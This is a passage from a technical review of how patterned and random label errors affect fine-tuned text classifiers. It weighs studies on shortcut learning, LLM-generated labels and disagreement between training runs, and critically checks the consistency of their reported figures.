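Early stopping made a large difference under random noise and none under the rule-based noise in Hausa. This suggests that BERT learned the general task first and memorised the random errors later, but learned the rules' errors along with the correct labels. The losses also support this. In the AG-News run with 70% random flips, when one wrong label and one correct label were paired at random, the wrong one had the higher loss more than 90% of the time. Under the rule-based noise, wrong and correct labels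 were much harder to tell apart by their loss.

The researchers used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, which might have favoured models that reproduced the noise. Using correct validation labels instead changed accuracy by only about one point on Hausa and two on Yorùbá.

The Hausa result has other possible causes. The training set contained only 2,045 headlines, and the error rates varied widely across topics. For the topic "Nigeria", wrong labels outnumbered correct ones, which would mislead a classifier even if the errors were unrelated to the wording. Zhu and colleagues also tried a correction that uses the true error rates between topics and should undo purely class-dependent noise. It raised accuracy on Yorùbá by 1.2 points and lowered it on Hausa by 0.4. The failure on Hausa suggests that uneven error rates don't explain all of the damage, but only weakly, because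 the correction also failed on IMDB with 45% random flips.

### When the shortcut is known

Rule-based labels have an advantage for testing link 1, because the experimenter knows which shortcuts the data contain. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used eight English datasets with such labels. One rule for IMDB marks a review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Another marks it negative if it contains "than this", "than the film" or "than the movie". A majority vote of the IMDB rules gives the correct label about 73.9% of the time.

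The researchers trained RoBERTa models on the rules' labels and repeatedly tested them against both those labels and the correct ones. They compared the standard model, pre-trained on about 100 billion words, with versions pre-trained on only 1 million and 10 million. The models with little pre-training fitted the rules' labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to exceed the rules' accuracy at any point in training. The standard model's predictions at first matched the correct labels more often than the rules' labels, although it had trained only on the latter. Its predictions then moved closer to the rules' labels as training continued.

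This is better evidence for link 1 than a drop in accuracy. The test texts were new, so a model could not reproduce the rules' mistakes on them just by memorising training examples. It must have learned a general pattern shared by those mistakes, most likely the keywords. The pre-training comparison is harder to interpret, because the version trained on 1 million words also had fewer weights.

A follow-up experiment supports the same interpretation. After training a model on the rules' labels, the researchers trained it further on a small number of correctly labelled examples, and varied the share of these that the rules had also labelled correctly. Accuracy was highest when this share was around 50% and fell substantially when it exceeded 70%. On most datasets, the further training worked reasonably well even when the rules had mislabelled all of these examples. Much of the improvement therefore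 came from examples the rules had mislabelled, as one would expect if the model had learned the rules.

Ordinary fine-tuning may stop before the model drifts far towards the rules, but practitioners can't rely on this. When the team used the rules' labels to choose stopping points and settings, none of the training methods they tested did much better than the rules themselves.

### Mistakes by people

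Human annotators' errors may be harder to describe because people don't apply fixed keyword lists. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) used Chong and colleagues' method to turn crowd workers' answers into label noise. They added this noise to the word-tagging dataset TweetNLP and the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, and averaged BERT's accuracy over five runs.

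| Wrong labels added | TweetNLP | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 82.0% |

Realistic noise is not always very harmful. Ten percent noise lowered scores by 9 points on TweetNLP but hardly at all on SNLI. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many of the "errors" in SNLI are ambiguous cases. In one of their examples, a man plays a seven-string bass on a stage, and the hypothesis is that he is playing an old guitar. The reference label is neutral, but the added label, contradiction, is also defensible. A model that learns to call such pairs contradictions has hardly learned anything false. This fits Oyen and colleagues' argument that errors near the boundary between classes do less harm than errors on clear examples.

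SNLI also had about 30 times as many training examples as TweetNLP, and 3 categories instead of 15. The study had no runs with random flips, so it cannot show how much of the TweetNLP loss came from the pattern of the errors.

*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares real with simulated label errors in named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. It contains versions of a clean training set with six kinds of real errors, including mistakes by experts, crowd workers, automatic tools and language models. Models performed significantly worse when trained with the real errors than with simulated ones.

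Agro and Aldarmaki's results also bear on link 3, that different runs learn different shortcuts. They expected ensembles to help because label noise might cause individual models to learn false correlations, an idea close to what Chong and colleagues had proposed. But when they averaged BERT models with different starting weights and settings, accuracy on TweetNLP was slightly lower than for a single model at every noise level. On SNLI it barely changed, apart from a 0.2-point gain at 10% noise. On the two datasets with rule-based labels, ensembling added 2.6 points for Yorùbá and lost 0.6 for Hausa.

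On TweetNLP, the runs probably made mostly the same mistakes. If each run had learned different mistakes from the wrong labels, averaging should have removed many of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers varied the training settings widely, and a few badly trained models can spoil an average.

Agro and Aldarmaki also tried to clean the data by removing examples with a high held-out loss. This reduced the share of wrong labels only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá. A model that has learned the rules' mistakes will give similar mistakes a low loss, which would explain the poor result. The threshold was also strict, since even the lowest value they tried, a loss of 6, means the model gave the recorded label a probability of only about 0.25%.

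### The same number of errors in different places

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran a more controlled experiment that kept the texts and the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only what the wrong labels were. They used Laya, a classifier that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. Laya is built on ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT with 395 million weights. A language model wrote and labelled all 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples.

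Khan and Misri used two kinds of noise. Random flips replaced the correct option with any other option. Confusable flips, a form of class-dependent noise, always replaced it with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with it. For example, login questions were labeled as password questions.

The last column of the table is for a much simpler classifier that was trained on the same labels but uses only counts of words and short strings of characters.

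| Noise | Laya's accuracy | Answers that differ from a clean run | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Simple classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 9.5% | – | – | 85.9% |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 8.1% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 10.9% | 6.4% | 3.0% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 17.7% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| 20% confusable | 79.4% | 13.9% | 10.0% | 2.6% | 75.8% |

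At a rate of 20%, confusable flips lowered performance by 7.4 points and random flips by 3.4. The confusable flips did almost as much damage as random flips at 40%. Pre-training seems to have protected Laya less against confusable flips than against random ones. Laya lost half as many points as the simple classifier from random flips, but almost three quarters as many from confusable flips.

This can happen without shortcuts, because label errors can change which label is most likely for an ambiguous message. Suppose a message is 55% likely to be about logging in and 45% likely to be about passwords. Annotators label 20% of login messages "password" and 20% of password messages as some third option. The message then has a 0.8 × 55% = 44% chance of being labeled "login" and a 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 47% chance of being labeled "password". The best prediction changes from "login" to "password",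 although clear login messages still get the right label 80% of the time. If the errors were spread randomly over a dozen options, "login" would still be the most likely label.

Each noisy result comes from a single run. The experiment had no condition with a fixed but randomly chosen wrong option, so it cannot separate the effect of concentrating the errors on one option from the effect of choosing a confusable one. Khan and Misri used the test examples to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the damage.

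Their results support link 4 only at low noise levels. The loss at 10% random noise was 0.2 points, with an interval from a 1.7-point loss to a 1.4-point gain. To estimate a realistic error rate, the researchers had a second language model label the test data, and its labels differed from the existing ones in 3.5% of cases. If the loss grows linearly with the noise rate, it would be about 1.3 points at 3.5% confusable noise and about 0.1 points at 3.5% random noise.

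More data seemed to help against random errors. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered the score by 3.4 points with the full training set and by 5.6 points with half of it. This is consistent with the earlier theory that additional data protects a core feature from uniform noise. There was no equivalent run for confusable flips.

Which examples are mislabeled can also matter. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model scored 82.3% when they chose the reviews to mislabel at random and 75.5% when they chose the most influential ones. Influence methods generally estimate how strongly each training example affects a model's predictions.

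Both versions had the same number of wrong labels, and with only two categories, each wrong label was the opposite of the correct one. The gap therefore suggests that errors on some examples do more damage than errors on others. But the influential reviews may not share a word or topic, so mislabelling them could push the model away from the correct rule without teaching it a shortcut. The gap may also partly reflect differences between runs, which were large for another model in the same study.

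Li and Sen's main experiments compared label errors with typing and grammar errors in the training texts. The table gives accuracy on clean Yelp test data.

| Model | Clean | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typing errors in 40% of texts | Grammar errors in 40% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
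| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

Typing and grammar errors made almost no difference, so the damage is specific to label errors. The 75.5% for GPT-2 is the result for influential reviews, which suggests that the table shows the effect of noise in those reviews rather than uniform noise. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered GPT-2's score by less than one point but Qwen2's by almost four, so whether link 4 holds depends on the model as well as the amount of noise.

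### Differences between runs

Llama-2's accuracy of 95.1% at 30% noise is higher than its accuracy on clean data, which suggests that chance played a large part. Li and Sen checked this by retraining the model at 40% noise with three more seeds, which gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. On clean labels, the same seeds gave between 94.0% and 94.5%.

The runs with 95.7% and 27.2% accuracy must have given different answers on at least 68.5% of the reviews. So label noise can greatly increase disagreement, as link 3 requires, but here average accuracy also fell sharply, contrary to link 4. Li and Sen suggest that at this noise level, small differences in training determine whether a run succeeds or fails.

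The failed run may not have learned a shortcut. Its score of 27.2% could mean that it learned to reverse the labels, or that it often wrote something other than a label. Llama-2 writes its answer as text, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the label. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.1% on the same test, presumably because it rarely answered in the expected form.

Li and Sen also used a measure called CKA to compare how two models represent the same texts internally. CKA equals 1 if the models arrange the texts identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. Pairs of clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while pairs of one clean and one noisy model scored between 0.11 and 0.42. Label noise therefore changed the representations much more than a new seed did, but CKA does not identify the features behind the change.

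Even without added noise, four runs in Khan and Misri's study disagreed on many test examples. Their accuracies were almost identical, from 86.8% to 86.9%, but pairs of them gave different answers on an average of 9.5% of the examples. Since each run was wrong on about 13.1%, the two runs in a pair must, on average, have both been wrong on the same 8.3% or more of the examples, which is at least 63% of each run's mistakes.

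Two clean runs typically gave different answers on 9.5% of the examples, which is the baseline for judging the noisy runs. At 10% random flips, the only noise level where accuracy hardly changed, the noisy run differed from a clean run on 8.1% of the examples, so there was no sign of extra disagreement.

This experiment compares a noisy run with a clean one, so it does not properly test link 3. If label noise caused every run to learn the same mistake, noisy runs would differ from clean runs but agree with each other. Measuring disagreement among noisy runs requires at least two per condition, and Khan and Misri trained one.

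The runs trained on noisy labels were also less confident. Average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy for the clean models and 12.3 points below accuracy for the models trained with 20% of labels flipped at random. Lower confidence alone could make runs disagree more often. Part of the drop came from the training procedure, which adjusted the confidence scores using data that also contained wrong labels.

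### Model size

A model with more capacity could learn an annotator's habits in finer detail. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this when they ranked 34 ImageNet classifiers on 1,428 test photographs for which most crowd workers had agreed on a different label from the original. NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking on the full test set.

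The original labels on these photographs are wrong. The large networks matched these wrong labels more often, and they had not trained on the photographs, so they had apparently learned some of the annotators' systematic mistakes. This supports links 1 and 2 if those mistakes follow features irrelevant to the task.

How the photographs were chosen may have contributed to the reversal. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels and included a photograph only if workers preferred the network's predicted label. This selection alone gave similar networks an advantage on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd, and ResNet-18 is a smaller network of the same design. The researchers saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, but only 18 photographs there had an agreed correction.

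Northcutt and colleagues do not establish the cause. The large networks may have learned from errors in the training labels, or their designers may have chosen settings that scored well on noisy validation labels.

The text experiments show no clear effect of model size. In Li and Sen's study, Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, lost less accuracy than GPT-2 on Yelp reviews at 40% noise. In question answering, the same amount of noise lowered Llama-2's score by 11.8 points and GPT-2's by 3.9, although GPT-2 started with a much lower score.

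### Mistakes a model would make anyway

One experiment found that patterned errors did less harm than random ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pre-trained models label data without human help. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It maximises

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples})$$

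and penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

The resulting labels were not perfect, but models learned well from them. To test whether the models were insensitive to wrong labels, the researchers took correct labels and randomly changed enough of them to match the accuracy of the model's own labels. Llama models did substantially better with their own labels than with the randomly changed ones.

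Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's labels fit its existing understanding of the task. Suppose a model misclassifies sarcastic reviews. If it labels a dataset, most of the wrong labels will be on sarcastic reviews, and training on them will barely change its predictions. An equal number of random errors would fall mostly on plain reviews, where they contradict the model's correct predictions.

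The harm done by a wrong label may therefore depend on how far it moves the model from its original predictions. A crowd worker's habit can teach the model a new false rule, while labels that repeat the model's own mistakes only confirm a false rule it already has. Training on those labels still leaves the mistakes uncorrected, and different runs are likely to share them because every run starts from the same pre-trained model.

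Another experiment by the same team supports this reading. They made a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model did not already associate good poems with the sun. A model's own labels are therefore unlikely to contain this kind of arbitrary shortcut, but a careless annotator's labels might.

This result may not carry over to fine-tuning. For the comparison with random errors, Wen and colleagues put the labelled examples in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged. Random errors have less chance to cancel out in a prompt, because it holds far fewer examples than a training set. The prompt for one of their tasks held about 160. In the fine-tuning experiments on AG-News, BERT was trained on 108,000 articles and tolerated very high rates of random error.

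### Why lower accuracy does not prove a shortcut

Wrong labels also reduce the useful information in a dataset. Khan and Misri estimated that their 2,818 examples gave the same accuracy as about 1,100 clean examples with 20% random flips, and about 455 with 20% confusable flips. A model trained on only 455 clean examples would also be less accurate, even though it hadn't learned any false rule from wrong labels.

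To find out whether a model has learned a shortcut, we have to look at which examples it gets wrong. Suppose label noise lowers accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews from 94% to 87%, which adds 70 errors. Of these reviews, 40 are favourable but contain the phrase "than the movie", and the clean model judged all 40 correctly. If the new errors were spread evenly, about 3 of them would be among these 40 reviews. If 35 were, the errors would be structured, and the phrase would be the most likely cause.

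The phrase would still be only a suspected cause, because reviews that compare a film with something else may be harder to judge for other reasons. A stronger test is to add the phrase to favourable reviews without changing their verdict, for example "I enjoyed this even more than the movie I saw last week", and see whether the prediction changes. The same edit should have less effect on a model trained with an equal number of random label errors. Zhu and colleagues (2023) could have run this test because they knew which keywords had led to the wrong labels, but they compared the models' predictions with the rules' labels and did not edit the texts.

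## Experiments that retrain models on the same labels

Link 3 is the claim that noisy labels make different runs pick up different shortcuts and disagree more. Because runs disagree to some extent whatever labels they train on, testing this claim requires fine-tuning a model several times on clean labels and several times on noisy ones, then comparing the disagreement within each group. Lu and Smith (2025) came close to this design in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. Their results partly support link 3, but some of their figures are hard to trust.

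### How much runs disagree without added noise

Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large with at least ten seeds per dataset, and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds. The table covers five two-category tasks. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and QNLI consists of questions paired with possible answers. In the other three, the model decides whether one text follows from another (RTE), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), or which option is the more plausible cause or effect of an event (COPA).

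| Dataset | Training examples | Model | Study | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 400 | RoBERTa-large | Zhou and colleagues | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| RTE | about 2,500 | BERT-large | Du and Nguyen | 28.7% | 13.8% |
| RTE | about 2,500 | RoBERTa-large | Du and Nguyen | 25.6% | 25.4% |
| RTE | about 2,500 | RoBERTa-large | Zhou and colleagues | 16.0% | 7.2% |
| SST-2 | about 67,000 | BERT-large | Du and Nguyen | 7.4% | 4.5% |
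| SST-2 | about 67,000 | RoBERTa-large | Du and Nguyen | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| SST-2 | about 67,000 | RoBERTa-large | Zhou and colleagues | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| QNLI | about 105,000 | RoBERTa-large | Zhou and colleagues | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| QQP | about 364,000 | RoBERTa-large | Zhou and colleagues | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Disagreement is usually lower with more training data, though Zhou and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between agreement and the logarithm of the training set's size. For the same model on SST-2, disagreement was more than twice as high in one of the two studies as in the other.

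Training settings can have a large effect on disagreement. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the versions of RTE in two benchmark collections. For the second version, they doubled the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Disagreement was 7.2% on the first version and 28.2% on the second. The standard deviation of accuracy on the second was 18 points, so some of those runs had probably failed to learn the task and therefore disagreed with every successful run.

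Du and Nguyen tried several methods for stabilising fine-tuning. One uses smaller learning rates for the layers nearest the input. With RoBERTa-large on RTE, it cut disagreement from 25.4% to 11.2% and raised accuracy by seven points. Another method gives the top five layers new random weights before fine-tuning. With BERT-large on RTE, it lowered disagreement from 13.8% to 10.0%, although accuracy fell by about a point. Disagreement can therefore change considerably when the labels stay the same, even if accuracy barely changes.

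Disagreement between runs trained on noisy labels has to be compared with disagreement between clean runs that use the same model, data and training settings. The spread in scores is a poor substitute for measuring disagreement directly. Du and Nguyen compared five procedures for training BERT-large on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. Mixout gave the smallest standard deviation in scores but the second-highest disagreement.

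### Krippendorff's alpha and unchanged predictions

Lu and Smith report two measures of agreement instead of the disagreement rate. The simpler one, the share of unchanged predictions, is the share of test examples that all five runs label the same way. An example counts as changed if even one run gives it a different label, so adding runs can only lower the share or leave it the same.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance:

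$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, averaged over all pairs of runs. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the probability that two predictions differ when drawn at random from the pooled predictions of all runs on all examples. Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In the earlier example with ten reviews and three runs, 20 of the 30 predictions were positive. Two predictions drawn from that pool differ 46% of the time. Pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 20% of reviews, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.46, or about 0.57. The share of unchanged predictions is 70%.

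The correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is very common. Suppose two models each label a random 95% of tweets "offensive". They disagree on only 9.5% of tweets, but their alpha is 0. The same disagreement rate in a balanced two-category task would give an alpha of about 0.81.

Du and Nguyen use Fleiss' kappa, which is closely related to alpha. With two categories, one minus kappa should be at least twice the disagreement rate, but their tables give almost identical values for the two. The raw disagreement rates are therefore safer to use than the kappa values.

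### Labels written by language models

Lu and Smith studied a common way to save money on labelling, in which a large language model labels the texts and a smaller, cheaper classifier trains on those labels. They used the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and included three labelled examples in each prompt. The language models' mistakes are feature-dependent noise, because some texts are harder for them than others.

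The classifier was RoBERTa-base, which trained for three passes over at most 5,000 texts. Lu and Smith fine-tuned it five times on the original labels and five times on the labels from each language model, with the same settings throughout. They used four datasets:

- IMDB, with equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews
- Ecommerce, product listings in four categories
- Manifestos, sentences from party manifestos about the past, present or future
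- Toxic, tweets containing hate speech, other offensive language or neither

The table gives averages over five runs, with alpha multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Source of training labels | Accuracy | Alpha | Unchanged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Original | 93.8% | 90.6 | 90.0% |
| IMDB | Qwen 3B | 93.3% | 90.0 | 89.7% |
| IMDB | Qwen 7B | 93.0% | 87.3 | 86.6% |
| Ecommerce | Original | 96.3% | 96.7 | 95.2% |
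| Ecommerce | Qwen 3B | 66.1% | 75.0 | 70.1% |
| Ecommerce | Qwen 7B | 92.7% | 79.2 | 69.4% |
| Manifestos | Original | 83.6% | 84.3 | 82.0% |
| Manifestos | Qwen 3B | 66.0% | 52.7 | 50.0% |
| Manifestos | Qwen 7B | 71.5% | 43.8 | 30.5% |
| Toxic | Original | 91.1% | 84.1 | 88.5% |
| Toxic | Qwen 3B | 86.9% | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Toxic | Qwen 7B | 83.9% | 68.5 | 77.5% |

By both measures, the runs agreed less with each other when they trained on a language model's labels than when they trained on the original labels, on all four datasets and with both language models. The effect was largest on Manifestos, where alpha fell from 84.3 to 52.7 with the 3B labels and to 43.8 with the 7B labels. All five runs gave the same answer on 82% of sentences after training on the original labels, but on only 30% after training on the 7B labels.

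Lu and Smith conclude that a larger language model does not make the classifiers more stable. This holds on IMDB and Manifestos, but on Toxic the classifiers were much more stable with the 7B labels than with the 3B labels. On Ecommerce, the classifiers were more stable with the 7B labels by one measure and less stable by the other.

To explain the instability, Lu and Smith divide a classifier's error into two parts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

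$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\right]$$

$P$ is the true distribution of labels for a text, $P_S$ is the language model's distribution and $\hat{P}$ is the distribution that the classifier learns. The first part, the gap between the language model and the truth, is the same for every run, so it produces shared errors. More training data cannot remove it, which fits another of their findings, that accuracy stopped improving sooner with the language models' labels. The second part, the gap between the classifier and the language model, can differ from run to run.

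According to Lu and Smith, the second part grows where the language model is furthest from the truth, because small fluctuations in the data do more damage there. The formula does not require this, and they acknowledge that they have not rigorously worked out the effect on variance. Near-ties could also explain it, as when a language model labels half of a group of similar sentences "present" and half "future".

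### Separating disagreement from lost accuracy

Most accuracies in the table fell along with alpha, and less accurate runs can disagree more. IMDB is the best dataset for separating the drop in alpha from the drop in accuracy, because accuracy there fell by less than one point.

IMDB has two equally common categories, and accurate classifiers predict them about equally often. Two predictions drawn at random therefore differ about half the time, so disagreement is approximately $(1-\alpha)/2$. For the original labels, the formula gives $(1-0.906)/2$, or 4.7%. The last column is the average error minus half the disagreement.

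| Training labels | Average error | Disagreement | Both runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3B | 6.7% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.1% | 6.4% | 3.9% |

The 7B labels added 0.9 points of error and 1.7 points of disagreement, close to the limit of 1.8 points, which is twice the loss in accuracy. Nearly all the additional errors occurred in only one of the two runs, so the share of reviews that both runs misjudged hardly changed. Disagreement rose by over a third while accuracy fell only slightly, as links 3 and 4 require.

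By contrast, the 3B labels added 0.5 points of error but only 0.3 points of disagreement, and the models shared most of the additional errors. Disagreement relative to error was slightly lower than with the original labels.

The two language models presumably made different kinds of mistakes, but Lu and Smith do not analyse the IMDB errors closely enough to show this. The 3B result could easily be chance, because it is only about as large as the standard deviation of disagreement across pairs in the SST-2 runs by Zhou and colleagues, which was about 0.3 points. The 7B effect is much larger, but the IMDB test set contained at most 2,000 reviews, so 1.7 points is at most about 33 reviews. Lu and Smith also used only one language model of each size, so a third model might have resembled either.

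### Replacing doubtful labels

If wrong labels cause the extra disagreement, correcting them should reduce it. Lu and Smith tried two ways of correcting the 7B labels. In the first, they replaced the labels the language model was most uncertain about with the original labels. They tried this with the most uncertain 5% and 25%, but do not specify which setting produced their reported results. In the second, they used the language model to label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used the original label wherever the model's label changed.

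Manifestos has three categories of unequal size, so alpha doesn't translate directly into a disagreement rate, but the rate can be bounded. Five runs form ten pairs. If a sentence's prediction changes between runs, at least four of the ten pairs disagree, which happens when one run differs from the other four. Average disagreement must therefore be at least 40% of the share of sentences whose prediction changed. It can be at most two-thirds of $1-\alpha$, because chance disagreement with three categories cannot exceed two-thirds.

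| Training labels for Manifestos | Average error | Alpha | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.4% | 84.3 | 7.2–10.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 34.0% | 52.7 | 20.0–31.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 28.5% | 43.8 | 27.8–37.5% |
| Qwen 7B, uncertain labels replaced | 28.9% | 59.8 | 18.9–26.8% |
| Qwen 7B, inconsistent labels replaced | 18.4% | 82.6 | 7.4–11.6% |

Here too, the 7B labels increased disagreement proportionally more than error. Disagreement was at most about two-thirds of the error rate with the original labels, but at least about equal to it with the 7B labels.

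Replacing the inconsistent labels brought both accuracy and agreement almost back to their original levels. This result contradicts the statement in Lu and Smith's introduction that neither method stabilised training. When a label changes with the examples in the prompt, the language model probably gives two labels nearly equal probability, and runs are most likely to disagree on such cases. A mistake that the language model makes with every prompt would remain after the correction, and the runs would tend to share it. However, the paper does not report how many labels were replaced. If the number was large, the classifiers were mostly training on the original labels again, and the improvement would be expected.

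The other method gives a more useful comparison because it left accuracy almost unchanged. Average error was 28.5% before the correction and 28.9% after it, but disagreement fell by at least one percentage point, from at least 27.8% to at most 26.8%, and probably by much more. We would expect this if wrong labels raised disagreement without much effect on accuracy.

Failed runs could also explain the difference. Lu and Smith report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the categories and therefore falls sharply when a model misses most examples of a rare one. Its standard deviation across runs was 8.0 points with the uncorrected 7B labels and 2.6 after the correction. Some of the uncorrected runs may have almost stopped predicting one category. Those runs would disagree with the others on many sentences, but this would not show that they had learned a different shortcut.

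On Toxic, replacing the inconsistent labels raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.2%, but alpha fell from 68.5 to 61.5. The share of unchanged predictions barely moved, from 77.5% to 77.2%. Alpha can fall while the number of changed predictions stays the same because it also depends on how evenly the five runs split and how common each category is. Replacing the uncertain labels barely changed alpha but lowered the share of unchanged predictions to 56.2%. At best, these results give no sign that correcting labels stabilised the classifiers on this dataset.

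### Figures that do not fit together

Some of Lu and Smith's results are inconsistent. On Manifestos, the five runs with 3B labels have a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.00, but they disagreed on half of the sentences and their macro-F1 scores varied by 3.7 points. Five models that differ this much are very unlikely to have made exactly the same number of mistakes.

A second problem is that two of the figures for IMDB after the replacement of inconsistent labels conflict. An alpha of 89.4 means that two runs disagree on about 5.3% of examples on average, but predictions changed across runs on only 5.3% of examples. With five runs and two categories, at most 60% of the pairs of runs can disagree on any one example, so the average disagreement could be at most 3.2%. The two figures would match if Lu and Smith had compared only two runs. The table also gives a macro-F1 of 83.45 beside an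 accuracy of 93.46, which is probably a typing error.

The Ecommerce results for the 7B labels are hard to believe because they imply that training on a language model's labels eliminated almost half of the errors that runs share. On 1,000 listings, the five runs would make about 363 mistakes in total. They disagreed on about 307 listings, and at least one run must be wrong on each of those. That leaves only 56 other mistakes, so an average pair of runs could both be wrong on at most 14 listings. The same calculation for the original labels gives at least 25. The results for the 3B labels on Toxic are hard to believe for the same reason, but less so.

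None of these problems affects the three IMDB results used to separate disagreement from lost accuracy. In each case, the share of changed predictions is consistent with the disagreement calculated from alpha. The Manifestos results for the 7B labels also pass these checks.

### Other explanations for the extra disagreement

Five runs is a small sample for measuring disagreement. They form ten pairs, but each run belongs to four of them, so one poor run can distort the average disagreement. On Toxic, accuracy with the 7B labels had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which could come from a single run scoring about 12 points below four equally accurate ones.

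The paper also does not specify whether the language model labelled each dataset once or again for every run. The prompts used randomly chosen examples, so new labels would contain different errors, which could make the classifiers disagree even if the seed had no effect. If the labels did change between runs, the experiment would measure how much the whole procedure varies, including the labelling. That matters to practitioners, but link 3 concerns runs on one fixed set of labels.

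Lu and Smith did not compare their results with uniform noise. They could have flipped labels at random until the error rate matched the language model's, then fine-tuned five more classifiers. If those classifiers had disagreed just as much, the pattern of the language model's mistakes would not be the cause of the disagreement. The paper does not report the error rates of the language model's labels, so adding this comparison would require labelling the texts again.

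Lu and Smith also did not look for shortcuts. They examined errors by hand and found that both the language model and the classifier did worse on rare categories. This error is structured, as link 2 predicts, but the runs seem to share it. A classifier can do poorly on a rare category because it has seen too few correct examples of it, without relying on a misleading word or phrase.

### Correcting labels with an ensemble

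Nahum and colleagues ran a correction experiment with one of the missing controls. They used their ensemble of large language models to look for errors in the training labels of their four text datasets, flagging a label if the ensemble strongly favoured a different one. They then either removed the flagged examples or switched their labels, and fine-tuned a DeBERTa-v3 model with five seeds. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

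Correcting the flagged labels improved performance by up to 4%, while the random changes did not help. When the ensemble was very confident, switching labels worked better than removing the examples. This makes sense because more than two-thirds of the labels that the ensemble contradicted with over 95% confidence were wrong. If the same proportion held in the training data, switching 90 such labels would correct at least 60 and introduce at most 30 new errors, without shrinking the dataset.

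Nahum and colleagues write that wrong labels harm a model's stability as well as its performance, but their main results are averages over the five seeds, which do not show whether the runs agreed more after the correction. Disagreement rates from the same runs would have tested link 3 better than Lu and Smith's corrections did, because the random changes served as a control that Lu and Smith lacked.

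### Disagreement at equal accuracy

No published study appears to have fine-tuned language models on labels with different amounts of noise and compared disagreement among the noisy runs with disagreement among equally accurate clean runs. Khan and Misri did only one run per noise condition, Li and Sen's noisy runs differed widely in accuracy, and Semenova and colleagues compared small decision trees.

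Lu and Smith's results for IMDB and for the corrected Manifestos labels are therefore the closest available evidence from fine-tuned language models. Both suggest that wrong labels can raise disagreement by more than expected from the change in accuracy. With the 3B labels on IMDB, the effect was either absent or too small to detect with five runs.

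## Whether separate runs rely on different features

Disagreement rates cannot distinguish runs that use different shortcuts from runs that differ only on near-ties, so Link 3, the claim that different runs pick up different shortcuts, needs evidence about which features each run uses. Chong and colleagues cited a study of image classifiers when they proposed the idea.

### Explanations that change with the seed

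In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed retrained image classifiers with different seeds, data orders and dropout rates, then compared explanations of the classifiers' predictions. Each explanation is a list of numbers estimating how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The researchers mainly used SHAP, a common method that estimates these contributions by changing the input and measuring how the output changes.

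To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. If it is right in a share $M_{ab}$ of cases for networks $a$ and $b$, the consistency of a group of networks is

$$C = 1 - \text{average of } 2\,|M_{ab} - 0.5| \text{ over all pairs}$$

Consistency is 100% if the simple classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. Networks trained to detect signs of fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays had a consistency of 33% when they differed only in their seed, so the simple classifier picked the right network about 83% of the time.

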